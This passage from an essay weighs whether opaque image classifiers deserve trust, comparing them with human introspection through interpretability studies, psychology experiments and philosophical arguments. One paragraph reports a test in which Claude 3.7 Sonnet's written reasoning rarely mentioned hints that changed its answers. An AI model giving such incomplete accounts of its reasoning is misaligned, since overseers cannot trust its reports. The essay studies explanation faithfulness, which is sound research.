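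A feature with an obvious meaning may also have no effect on the label. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point about features whose most strongly activating images all look alike. To find out what affects the label, researchers have to intervene on the network. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, did so in vision transformers. For a category such as "zebra", they took photographs and made copies with the animal erased and the background filled in. Then, one connection at a time, they replaced the signal from the original photograph with the signal from the erased copy. If the score for "zebra" barely changed, they dropped the connection. The remaining connections form a faithful circuit if the network still classifies about as accurately when only they carry information about the animal.

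They used a similar method on a known weakness of CLIP, which may label a picture according to words added to it. They found the connections responsible and suppressed the signal there, which made CLIP more resistant to the added words. This answers Buckner's question about how to correct an error, even though nobody has described what each of those connections computes.

Accounts of whole networks are still approximate. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained simpler substitutes for one type of component in every layer of CLIP. The substitutes typically reproduced 89 to 95 percent of the variance in that component's output and did worst in the middle layers. Replacing the components in later layers preserved CLIP's accuracy well, but errors can build up when many consecutive layers use substitutes.

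### Evolving images for a monkey's neurons

Activation maximisation needs the derivative of a unit's activity, which a program calculates from the weights. Nobody has the weights of a brain, so neuroscientists search by trial and error. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) describe the method in *XDream*. A generator network turns lists of numbers into images, a monkey looks at the images, and an electrode measures the response. A genetic algorithm then uses the lists that produced the strongest responses to create the next batch.

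In 2019 Carlos Ponce and colleagues evolved images to activate single neurons in monkeys. The images were mixtures of fragments, about as strange as those generated from the Inception network. Buckner concludes that strange images are not evidence that networks are especially opaque, because single neurons in a primate's brain probably have no intelligible role either.

But some of the strangeness could come from the generator. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior* explains that a generator of this kind can produce images that don't resemble any particular object. It can also combine contours, spots, colours and textures in an enormous number of ways, many of them reminiscent of objects or their parts. Wang and Ponce therefore compared two generators, one that tends to make texture-like patterns and one that makes realistic pictures of objects.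 In each session they chose one recording site in a macaque's brain and ran a search with each generator at the same time. They showed each image for 100 milliseconds and scored it by the site's average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. The table shows how many searches clearly raised the firing rate.

| Area | Texture-like images | Object-like images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
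| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In the back (posterior) part of IT, both searches also ended at similar firing rates. For one site there, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator produced a bird on grass, with a similar curve in its neck. Wang and Ponce infer that many of these neurons respond to a local feature rather than to a whole object. The general evidence for this is statistically clear but weak. When they mapped which parts of each image best predicted a site's response, the maps for its two final images had a median correlation of only 0.13, compared with about zero for maps from different sites.

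In posterior IT, texture-like images also produced stronger responses between 50 and 90 milliseconds, while object-like images produced stronger ones from 110 milliseconds onward. Convolutional networks show no such change over time, and the texture generator excited their units more at every layer tested, including the last. This is another sign that IT differs from these networks, although the two generators differ in design and training as well as in the images they make. The object generator rarely produces an image without an object, so its failures in V1 may reflect the limited range of images it can make.

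Wang and Ponce describe a neuron in a monkey that responds to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, much like the network unit that responds to cats and cars. Each might be detecting a small feature that the pictures share, or it might have several unrelated roles. Olah and colleagues were able to study the network unit by making images that excite it and tracing its connections. Wang and Ponce think a shared feature is more likely for the monkey's neurons, but they can't trace the wiring to check.

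### Which is better understood

The network is better understood if understanding means knowing how a part works. For the curve detectors, researchers know most of what excites them, which earlier units drive them and which later units use them, and they have built working replicas. Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, a test nobody can yet attempt on a neuron in IT.

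The advantage is much smaller for explaining a whole decision. Researchers can inspect every number in a large network, but nobody can fully trace why it called a particular photograph a dog. So far, researchers understand a few parts in detail and have rough approximations of the rest.

Knowledge of human vision also lasts longer than knowledge of a particular network. Wolff and colleagues could rely on measurements of contrast sensitivity from 1979 because human eyes have not changed since. Engineers replace their networks every year or so, and findings about one may not apply to the next. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four convolutional networks but described their evidence that features recur across networks as anecdotal. If the owner of a new network keeps its weights secret, outside researchers can't look inside it for those features.

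## How well people can explain what they see

When asked how they know that a photograph shows an elephant, people may cite visible evidence, such as the trunk, which anyone can check by looking at the picture. They may also say that they noticed the trunk first and that it was enough to convince them, which is a claim about the process in their head. They can also say how confident they are.

People can correctly describe what is in an image but be wrong about how they recognised it. Someone may say they recognised an elephant by its trunk, and the trunk may be there, even though they actually used the animal's outline. People who can't point to any evidence may still know whether they are guessing.

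### Reasons for choices

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. On this view, people explain a choice by naming a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and they are right only when that cause happens to be the real one.

In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

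In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then did tasks such as naming a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the word they were meant to prompt ("Tide", for example), from 10 to 20 percent. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Some of these explanations were probably true. If 10 percent of students would have given the prompted word anyway, the pairs caused about half of those answers, and the experiment can't show which half.

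People also gave credit to things that had no detectable effect. Students read an extract from a novel, but some were given a version without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson thought both groups were relying on a shared theory about what moves readers.

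The experiment closest to vision used two filmed interviews with the same teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Most people who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said these features had made them dislike him, but their dislike had actually changed how they judged the features. However, the experiment tested how people judge someone's appeal rather than how they recognize what they see.

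None of these studies tested how people recognise objects. Nisbett and Wilson took it as established that people have almost no awareness of perceptual processes, and asked whether the same was true of choices and judgements. They thought it would be absurd to ask someone how much they had relied on converging lines to judge depth. It is very plausible that people can't report how they used the lines, since nobody can feel their primary visual cortex at work, but they can still report that the lines converge.

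Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in daily life. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called their review of earlier research selective and argued that demand characteristics, or cues about which answers the experimenter expects, could explain their data. For example, someone asked to judge quality has an obvious reason not to say they chose an item because it was on the right.

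The same critique objects to treating agreement between participants and onlookers as evidence that participants lack self-knowledge. This is a good objection, because a driver who stops at a red light knows why they stopped, even though a pedestrian watching would give the same explanation. Other critics reanalysed a related experiment by Nisbett and found clear evidence that people had some access to what had influenced them. The studies therefore show that people can be badly wrong about why they chose something, but not that they usually are.

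### Defending a choice they didn't make

The stockings experiment shows a pattern across a group but can't show that position influenced any particular person. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual false explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive in each pair. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

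People noticed only 13 percent of the 354 swaps at the time. Including every suspicion they reported afterwards raised the figure to at most 26 percent. They noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more when the two faces looked very different.

Many people went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters judged these explanations to be as detailed, emotional and certain as explanations of real choices. Some people mentioned features that only the wrong face had, which couldn't have been the reason for their choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say that they liked her dark hair. The woman in the photograph they were looking at did have dark hair, so they described what they saw correctly but were wrong about why they had chosen.

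Other people described the face they had actually chosen, for instance by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn-looking woman. Johansson and colleagues count these as truthful reports because they still reflected something about the original choice after the swap.

Johansson and colleagues named this effect choice blindness. It concerns preference, so neither face was the right answer, and a person could easily find something to like in both. Someone who had just said "dog" and then received a picture of a cat would probably object. The researchers also have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if they had been asked to look for them.

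Eyewitness identification is closer to object recognition, because the witness has to say who someone is. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) describes a criminal case that seems to involve choice blindness. The defendant's solicitor discovered a miscommunication about the identification only two years later, while reviewing the tapes for an appeal. But recognising a stranger from a single encounter is much harder than recognising a dog, so even this case is weak evidence about everyday vision.

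### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left half can produce speech. Experimenters can therefore give the right half information that the patient can act on but can't talk about.

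Michael Gazzaniga's *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) describes a test in which the left half of a split-brain patient's brain received a picture of a bird's foot and the right half a picture of a snowstorm. The patient's right hand pointed to a chicken and the left hand to a shovel. When Gazzaniga asked about the shovel, the patient said it was for cleaning out a chicken shed. *A little history goes a long way* recounts another test, in which experimenters showed the words "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood up and explained that he had needed to stretch.

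These patients fluently explained their actions without any information about the real cause, and they apparently didn't notice that anything was missing. This is limited evidence of how often healthy people do the same, because the surgery had removed information that a speaker would normally have. The patients were also right about what they could see, but mistaken about why their hand had pointed or why they had stood up.

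The evidence comes from few patients. The review *Split-Brain* notes that their operations differed and that decades of research have turned up exceptions and experimental confounds. Gazzaniga gives an example of how easily researchers can misread these patients. When one half of a patient's brain received the word "bow" and the other "arrow", the patient drew a bow and arrow, as if the halves had shared the words. But with "sky" and "scraper", the patient drew a sky and a scraper instead of a tall building, because the two halves were taking turns drawing.

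### Sorting chicks

Experts provide better evidence about perception, because their answers can be marked right or wrong. Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after hatching, when the two look almost identical. Expert sexers examine a tiny bump under the chick's tail. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they often claim to have no idea how they decide. Yet they can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 percent accuracy, looking at each for about half a second, according to *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987).

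Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years and asked him to circle the important region in a set of photographs. They found that the circled regions contained a bump that is usually rounded outward in males and flat or pointed in females. They explained this difference on a single page with a few sketches.

They then showed 18 photographs, mostly of rare and difficult cases, to 36 people who had never sexed a chick. Half of them spent about a minute reading the page before trying again, and their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 percent. The others, who had no instructions, fell from 59 to 54 percent. Five professionals scored 72 percent on the same photographs. The page also changed which photographs people found hard. The correlation between their accuracy on each photograph and the professionals' rose from 0.21 before reading it to 0.82 afterwards.

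This is good evidence that much of the sexers' skill depends on a feature that people can describe. Some sexers had told the researchers that males looked "round" and females "pointy". None of them remembered seeing simple diagrams in training, because they had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. They may therefore have had trouble explaining their skill partly because they had never needed to describe what they saw.

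The page doesn't cover the whole skill. Sexers also learn to recognise rare types, and they can gently squeeze a live chick to make the shape of the bump clearer. Biederman and Shiffrar think it highly unlikely that their students, after one minute of instruction, could match professionals at work.

### A glimpse of a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes feel that a breast X-ray looks wrong before they have found anything specific. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested this feeling by showing radiologists each image for half a second. The radiologists rated how abnormal the image looked, then marked where the problem was on an outline of the breast.

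The researchers measured performance with *d*′, which corrects for a tendency to say "abnormal" too often or too rarely:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve. A radiologist who is guessing scores 0. One who flags 72 percent of the abnormal images and 28 percent of the normal ones scores about 1.17. When the radiologists saw one breast at a time, their average was 1.16, but they couldn't mark the location of the abnormality reliably better than chance. They also scored 0.59 on images of the healthy breast of women who had cancer in the other one. There was no visible tumour for them to point to in those images, so they must have been responding to something spread through the tissue.

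Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, disputed the idea that radiologists can detect a tumour without knowing where it is. They showed 12 experienced readers some mammograms for a quarter of a second and others for a full second. When readers correctly flagged an abnormal image after the shorter exposure, they marked the tumour's exact location about 35 percent of the time if the breast tissue was not dense and 11 percent if it was, compared with 4.4 percent by chance. Many of the remaining marks were close to the tumour, and lucky guesses could account for most of the others.

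Differences in the images may explain some of the disagreement. Carrigan and colleagues used only single, well-defined masses, while the earlier research included tissue distortions with no clear edge. Their results make it likely that radiologists often have a rough idea of where a mass is. But those results don't explain the finding for the healthy breast, which remains the best evidence that an expert can see a sign of disease without being able to point to it.

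Looking longer doesn't seem to make this impression much more informative. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, radiologists' first impressions were about as informative after half a second as with no time limit. People without training performed at chance in both conditions, so the ability depends on expertise.

### Confidence

Even when experts can't name the evidence, their confidence can be informative. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018), 23 readers saw 200 mammograms for half a second each and scored them from 0 (confident it was normal) to 100 (confident it was abnormal). The researchers summarised the scores as the area under a curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen image from a woman with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

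| Images compared with normal ones | Median area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Breast with cancer | 0.81 |
| Healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other | 0.65 |
| Earlier image, signs of cancer visible in hindsight | 0.64 |
| Earlier image, no visible sign of cancer | 0.56 |

The more suspicious a reader found an image, the higher the chance of disease, even when the image was taken before anyone could see a tumour. The effect in these early images is small, and three of the 23 readers didn't show it. A doctor couldn't diagnose anyone from a reader's suspicion score, but it contains information that the reader couldn't have put into words.

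People's confidence in an answer doesn't reliably show how well they can locate or explain what they saw. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists who were more confident that an image was abnormal were no better at locating the abnormality. People in the face experiment were as certain when defending the wrong photograph as when defending the right one. Of those who missed every swap, 84 percent believed they would have noticed such a trick.

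Feedback probably helps explain why some experts know when to doubt themselves. One hatchery paid its chick sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone less than about 97 percent accurate lost money. The sexers showed ambiguous birds to colleagues, and if they disagreed, they cut the bird open to check. People don't get this kind of feedback on their reasons for finding a face attractive.

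### Testing a reason by covering it

Experimenters can test a person's explanation without trusting their introspection. If someone says they recognised an elephant by its trunk, an experimenter can cover the trunk and see whether other people take longer to recognise the elephant or fail to. The ClickMe research did something similar on a larger scale and found that players' reports of visible evidence were at least partly right.

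The test can mislead when any one of several features is enough for recognition. Suppose someone can recognise an elephant from either its trunk or its ears. Covering only one of them changes nothing, so an experimenter who covered each in turn would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The experimenter would have to cover both at once to see their effect.

Testing one person's explanation of one judgement is also hard, because someone who has seen the whole elephant will remember it when the covered version appears. Experimenters therefore have to use new viewers or new pictures, and the results show what people generally rely on but not what that person relied on for that judgement.

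### LIME and heat maps

Researchers use the same idea to explain the answers of image classifiers. LIME, the program that fits a simple sum to a network's behaviour, divides a picture into regions and hides different combinations of them. It records the network's score for each version, then looks for weights that make

*g* = *w*₀ + Σₖ *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

as close as possible to those scores, where *z*ₖ is 1 if region *k* is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Versions that are more like the original picture count for more. The regions with the largest weights become the explanation.

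A sum of this kind can mislead when features can replace each other. Imagine a network that gives "dog" a score of 1 if it detects either a head or legs, and 0 otherwise. If all four versions of the picture count equally, the best-fitting sum has a constant of 0.25 and a weight of 0.5 for each region:

| Visible regions | Network's score | Score from the simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Head and legs | 1 | 1.25 |
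| Head only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Legs only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

The explanation correctly identifies the head and legs as the features that matter. But it suggests that hiding the head would lower the score by half a point, when hiding it would not change the score.

Anyone who can run an image classifier can check a LIME explanation without understanding the network's weights. They can hide part of the image, such as the head, and compare the network's new score with the one LIME predicts. This shows how well the explanation predicts the network's behaviour, but not whether it describes the network's internal steps. Peters argues that people can't check the accuracy of such explanations because the original network is opaque, but that claim is too strong for images.

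Heat maps colour the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. Many of them, like the attribution maps in the ClickMe research, measure the effect of tiny changes to each pixel. Dimming the head slightly wouldn't change the same imaginary network's score, so this kind of map could be blank over the regions the network needs. Some popular kinds also look almost the same after researchers replace the weights in a network's later layers with random numbers. Those maps mostly trace edges in the picture, so they can look convincing while showing little about what the network has learned.

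Even an accurate heat map shows only which parts of an image influenced the network's classification. If it highlights a dog's ear, the network might be using the ear's shape, its fur or its contrast with the background. A person who says "the ears are pointed" at least names a property, though it may not be the one they used to recognize the dog.

### Reasons from multimodal models

Multimodal models can name properties too. A model asked why a picture shows a dog may mention a wet nose and floppy ears, much as a person would. It produces this text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the picture, the question and the text so far. If the model gives its answer before its reasons, the written reasons can't have caused the answer. If it writes its reasons first, they can affect the answer, but so can features of the picture that the model doesn't mention.

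The visible evidence in such an explanation may be wrong. Models were particularly weak at counting in the tests by Su and colleagues, so if a model's explanation for its answer is that there are five birds in a tree, the count may be off.

Researchers can test separately whether the reasons are faithful, much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people. They add something that should influence the answer, confirm that the answer changes, and see whether the explanation mentions the addition. For example, they could print the word "wolf" across a photograph of a dog, since added words are known to mislead CLIP. If a model changed its answer to "wolf" and cited the animal's grey coat and pointed ears, its explanation would be unfaithful even if the dog had both. People make the same mistake when they explain a choice by praising the dark hair of a woman they didn't choose.

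In 2025, Anthropic ran a test of this kind on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using written questions, some with a hint about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The model is now old, and questions without pictures are only indirect evidence about explanations of images. But the result shows that a model can write detailed reasoning before it answers and still leave out something that changed the answer.

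People leave out causes too, as the students did with the word pairs, but their explanations are harder to test. A model can start each attempt with no memory of the last, so researchers can show it the same photograph hundreds of times, with and without the added word, to tell whether the word changed its answer to that photograph. Nisbett and Wilson could only estimate how many of their students the word pairs had influenced.

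## The argument from human opacity to trust in opaque models

Some computer scientists, when asked whether AI systems should have to explain themselves, have pointed out that people's own explanations are unreliable. At an event in Sydney in 2017, Google's research director, Peter Norvig, said that people make a decision first and generate an explanation when someone asks, and that this "may not be the true explanation", according to Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*. He thought machine learning might come to work the same way, with engineers training one system to give answers and a second to explain them.

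Norvig thought explanations were good to have, but he also wanted the outputs checked rather than simply trusted. He imagined being refused a loan and told that he didn't have enough collateral. That might be the real reason, or the lender might have objected to the colour of his skin, and he couldn't tell which from the explanation alone. Someone who examined the lender's decisions across many applicants could detect such bias.

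Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has also warned against relying on explanations. *Shark or Baseball?*, an article in WIRED, quotes his remark that if you ask people to explain a decision, "you are forcing them to make up a story". The article presents this as a problem that people and computers share. Doubt about explanations does not by itself justify trusting a system that gives none.

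### The premises

Getting from these remarks to trust in an image classifier takes four premises:

1. People can't explain how they recognise things.
2. It is reasonable to rely on their recognition anyway.
3. Deep classifiers are no more opaque than people in the respect that matters.
4. Whatever excuses one opaque classifier for lacking an explanation also excuses another that is equally reliable.

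If all four claims are true, the lack of an explanation is no reason to distrust a deep classifier that is as reliable as a person. Suppose a radiologist and a network each classify 90 percent of a hospital's scans correctly, and no one can explain how either does it. A hospital that accepts the radiologist's classifications would need some other reason to reject the network's.

The conclusion doesn't imply that any particular network is reliable or rule out other reasons for distrust, such as a lack of testing at that hospital. The argument also depends heavily on what "the respect that matters" means. A network's weights are easier to inspect than a brain's synapses, but a person's mistakes may be easier to anticipate, so the comparison can favour either side.

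### Loans and bail

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) make the best-known philosophical argument of this kind in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, which is about official decisions on loans, bail, parole and prison sentences rather than vision. They believe people should have a legal right to an explanation when an algorithm makes such a decision, and dispute only what form it should take.

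Some proposals would require access to an AI system's inner workings. In 2018, for example, a committee of the UK House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that no human decision maker meets this standard. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence and say how much each one counted, but can't report how their brain arrived at those weights.

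They think explanations of algorithms should resemble the ones people ordinarily give each other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to explain behaviour: by physics, by how a system's parts work together, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, a friend wants to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, not which of her neurons fired. Similarly, a car insurer's program could tell a driver that night-time trips had counted against them, and that they would have qualified for the lowest price if no more than 10 percent of their driving had been at night.

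Zerilli and colleagues mention perception only in passing, when they quote a description of the brain as a black box that makes people duck when someone swings a bat at their eyes, so applying their argument to vision requires an extra step. The argument is stronger for vision in one way, since people have even less access to how they see than to how they weigh up a loan application. But explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are also less useful for vision, because someone who calls an animal a dog usually has no motive to report and can only point to what is visible.

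In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the 2019 argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that AI systems should be more transparent.

This version is clear, but its conclusion is stronger than the original's. Zerilli and colleagues say they are inclined to join those calling for more transparency, and doubt only that the kind people often demand is always useful. They claim only that AI already matches people "in some respects". They would also accept a stricter standard for machines that could become far more accurate and less biased than people. Their position is closer to the view that the standard should depend on how much is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides, unless someone can give a good reason to treat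 the two differently.

### Why people demand less of each other

Buckner thinks critics often compare machines with an inflated picture of people, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". He first described it in research on animals. Some experimenters had tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap but chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. They could overlook the difference because they assumed human performance didn't depend on that kind of support. Similarly, a critic who faults a network for being uninterpretable may assume that people can look inside their own minds and report what caused their decisions.

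Buckner argues that opacity counts against networks only if some obvious alternative is less opaque, and the alternative critics usually have in mind is an adult human. This supports the premise that networks are no more opaque than people. It doesn't establish that the same standard should apply to both, and Buckner grants that there may be good reasons to demand more of networks.

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested one explanation of why people demand less explanation from each other than from algorithms. In three experiments with about 400 people each, participants rated how well they understood a decision maker's process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half of them had to explain the process in detail before rating it. In one experiment, the decision maker was either a radiologist or an algorithm that examined MRI scans for disease.

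| Decision maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm judging defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm judging job applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People at first thought they understood the radiologist much better than the algorithm, by 1.52 points. Among those who had tried to explain the process, the difference was only 0.33 points. For the recruiter, the difference after trying to explain was still 0.80 points.

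Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does it the same way. To test this, they asked some participants to write about how they differed from a radiologist. These participants' ratings of how well they understood the radiologist fell by only 0.36 points after they tried to explain the process, compared with 1.06 for participants who hadn't done the writing task. The writing task made no clear difference to ratings of the algorithm.

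In another experiment, people read that judging a defendant's risk of reoffending was either easy or very difficult for ordinary people. When they tried to explain how a judge does it, those in the "easy" group lost 1.38 points of confidence in their understanding, and those in the "difficult" group lost 0.48. Again, what people read had no clear effect on how they rated the algorithm. Both results fit the idea that people use themselves as a model for other people but much less for machines.

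This is good evidence that the public overestimates how well it understands human experts, but Bonezzi and colleagues assume without evidence that experts and algorithms are equally opaque. The participants were online volunteers rating their own understanding, and a radiologist's colleagues may know much more about how radiologists work. Even if people demand more of algorithms for a poor reason, there may be a better reason to do so.

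Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that it may harm society to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people who are less accurate. This conclusion applies only if the algorithms are in fact more accurate. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, calls this an important condition that needs clear evidence in fields such as hiring and healthcare.

### Reasons as commitments

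Peters objects that this debate treats an explanation only as a report about the past. When people give a reason, they also commit themselves to acting on it. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with equally little experience, her colleagues will probably criticise her. So even if something else caused the first rejection, she has a motive to make experience count in later decisions, and her explanation may become true of them.

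A program such as LIME, which explains a classifier from the outside, has no such effect on the classifier. Peters imagines a system that uses prisoners' ethnicity to predict whether they will reoffend. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explaining program lists age as the factor the system used. This explanation will sometimes predict the system's answers correctly, but it will remain false until a programmer notices and fixes the error.

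Follow-up experiments on choice blindness give this idea some support. People who had defended the wrong photograph kept picking that face when they later chose between the same two again. In another experiment, which Peters also cites, researchers misled people about which side of a political question they had supported. Many accepted the false feedback and gave reasons for the opposite view. Their attitudes were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

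These results show that explanations can make people more predictable, but not that the explanations reveal what caused the original choice. The people in the experiments became committed to choices they had never made. A commitment also does little to help the person affected by the first decision, such as the applicant the recruiter already rejected.

The objection is even weaker for perception. A recruiter can decide to give experience more weight, but someone who says they recognised an elephant by its trunk can't make their visual system use the trunk next time. Nobody would call them inconsistent for recognising another elephant whose trunk was hidden.

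People have more control when they can look slowly. A radiologist who calls a mass suspicious because of its irregular edge can deliberately check the edge of the next one. Beginners also got better at sexing chicks once researchers told them what to look for. Giving reasons can therefore shape careful inspection, but probably has little effect on what people recognise at a glance.

Peters also argues that an expert's opaque intuition can have a transparent origin. Medical students learn explicit rules, apply them slowly, and practise until the judgement becomes automatic. They may forget the rules, but the habit still came from reasons that other doctors had examined. A network, by contrast, finds its own correlations in the training data. Peters accepts that prejudices can become automatic in the same way, so this origin does not guarantee sound judgement.

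This may describe some medical expertise, but not how people learn to recognise dogs, which children can do before they can follow a list of criteria. The training of professional chick sexers was also closer to training a network on labelled examples than to learning a rule.

Another reply is that someone other than the decision-maker can explain the decision. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that knowledge of social norms can make human decisions more intelligible than those of AI, even when the people who made them can't give their reasons. In vision, outsiders have sometimes explained a skill that the people who had it struggled to describe, as with the chick sexers.

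Outsiders can study networks too, and have explained some small parts in detail. But most people already know a good deal about when other people misjudge what they see, such as in the dark, from far away or in a hurry, and much less about when a network misjudges an image. This makes human vision easier to use sensibly, even though it is no easier to explain.

In 2022, Peters wrote about explanation programs that run separately from the classifier. A multimodal model that writes its reasons before its answer is a harder case, because the reasons can affect the answer. But the reasons it gives for one answer may not affect its next answer. For example, it might call one animal a wolf because of its pointed ears, then call another animal with pointed ears a dog because of its collar.

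*Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) argues that explanations need to be consistent with one another and rely on as few principles as possible. A system that can invent a new principle for every output doesn't give people what they want from an explanation. Unlike a person's private motives, this consistency is easy to test. If a model's explanation cites pointed ears, for example, researchers can show it many animals with and without them.

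### Institutions that check people

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure disputes the claim that we rely on opaque human judgement alone. In Peters's summary, Maclure argues that institutions govern human decisions through legal norms and other social checks, which can make up for the limits of individual minds. If it is reasonable to rely on people because of those checks, the same reason doesn't apply to a network that operates without them.

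Zerilli and colleagues doubt that the checks work as well as people assume. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Research on prejudicial news coverage has found that it affects judges and jurors similarly. Asking people to justify themselves to a group may not help much either. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if that person added "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

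Zerilli and colleagues admit that how people behave in a photocopier queue is poor evidence about courts. Imperfect checks may still be much better than none. A better reply to Maclure is that institutions can check machines too. A hospital can have a second reader examine the same scan, compare the network's answers with biopsy results, and record the network's mistakes. Maclure's point is then a reason to build such checks before using a network.

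Some decisions are hard to check without reasons. A borrower, for example, can't appeal effectively against a loan refusal without knowing the basis for it. People can often check a perceptual judgement without reasons, by comparing it with the thing itself. Someone who doubts the label "dog" can look at the photograph again, and a hatchery can cut open a chick whose sex is unclear. Explanations are more valuable when no such comparison is possible, or when the answer will come too late to help.

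Institutions also can't be the whole reason for trusting human sight. People rely on it to cross a road or find their keys, and no institution checks those judgements.

### Features without names

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, deny that people and networks are always opaque in the same way. One of their examples is a network that decides whether a picture contains a dog. It has 1,200 inputs that represent the colours of pixels, and they imagine that one of its decisive features is

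*x*₁⁷ · (1/*x*₂³) · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅.

If *x*₁ is 1, *x*₂ and *x*₄ are 0.5, and *x*₅ is 0.125, the feature has a value of 1 × 8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2. If *x*₂ rises to 1, the value falls to 0.25. Anyone can calculate the value, but nobody can say what the feature means, as they could for a feature like having four legs. The formula is invented, and real networks build their features mainly from weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, but the same problem can arise.

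Günther and Kasirzadeh call a system a "proper black box" if nobody can express its reasons as beliefs. They point out that, for Dennett, attributing beliefs to a system is legitimate only if doing so reliably predicts its behavior. Perhaps the network would have answered "dog" if one pixel had been blue, but the same pixel may make no difference in the next picture, so attributing a belief about that pixel to the network doesn't help predict its answers.

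On this argument, a proper black box needs an explanation of its design, which nobody demands of people. This solution is less convincing than the description of the problem. If the problem is that no one understands the formula, an explanation that contains the same formula won't help most people either, though it could give engineers something to test.

Human vision, like a deep image classifier, seems to use features that nobody can name, and people may not have used the features they mention. If an explanation has to state what actually led to the classification, people's explanations of their own recognition are usually no better than a network's.

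Human vision and image classifiers differ more in how predictable they are than in how well we understand their mechanisms. The rule "it says 'dog' when it sees a dog" predicts most of the answers that a person or a good network gives to ordinary photographs. The rule fails for a network when someone has altered the photograph in ways that people barely notice. The premise that networks are no more opaque than people is therefore plausible if opacity means not knowing the mechanism, but much less plausible if it means not knowing what the system will do in unfamiliar conditions.

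Explanations that only approximate a network may still be useful. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, compares them to the ideal gas law, which ignores much of what real molecules do but still helps people understand gases. The comparison is fair if users know where the approximation is inaccurate, as physicists do for gases. Users of an image classifier can find this out by hiding parts of the picture, as LIME does.

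### Justifying an answer without explaining it

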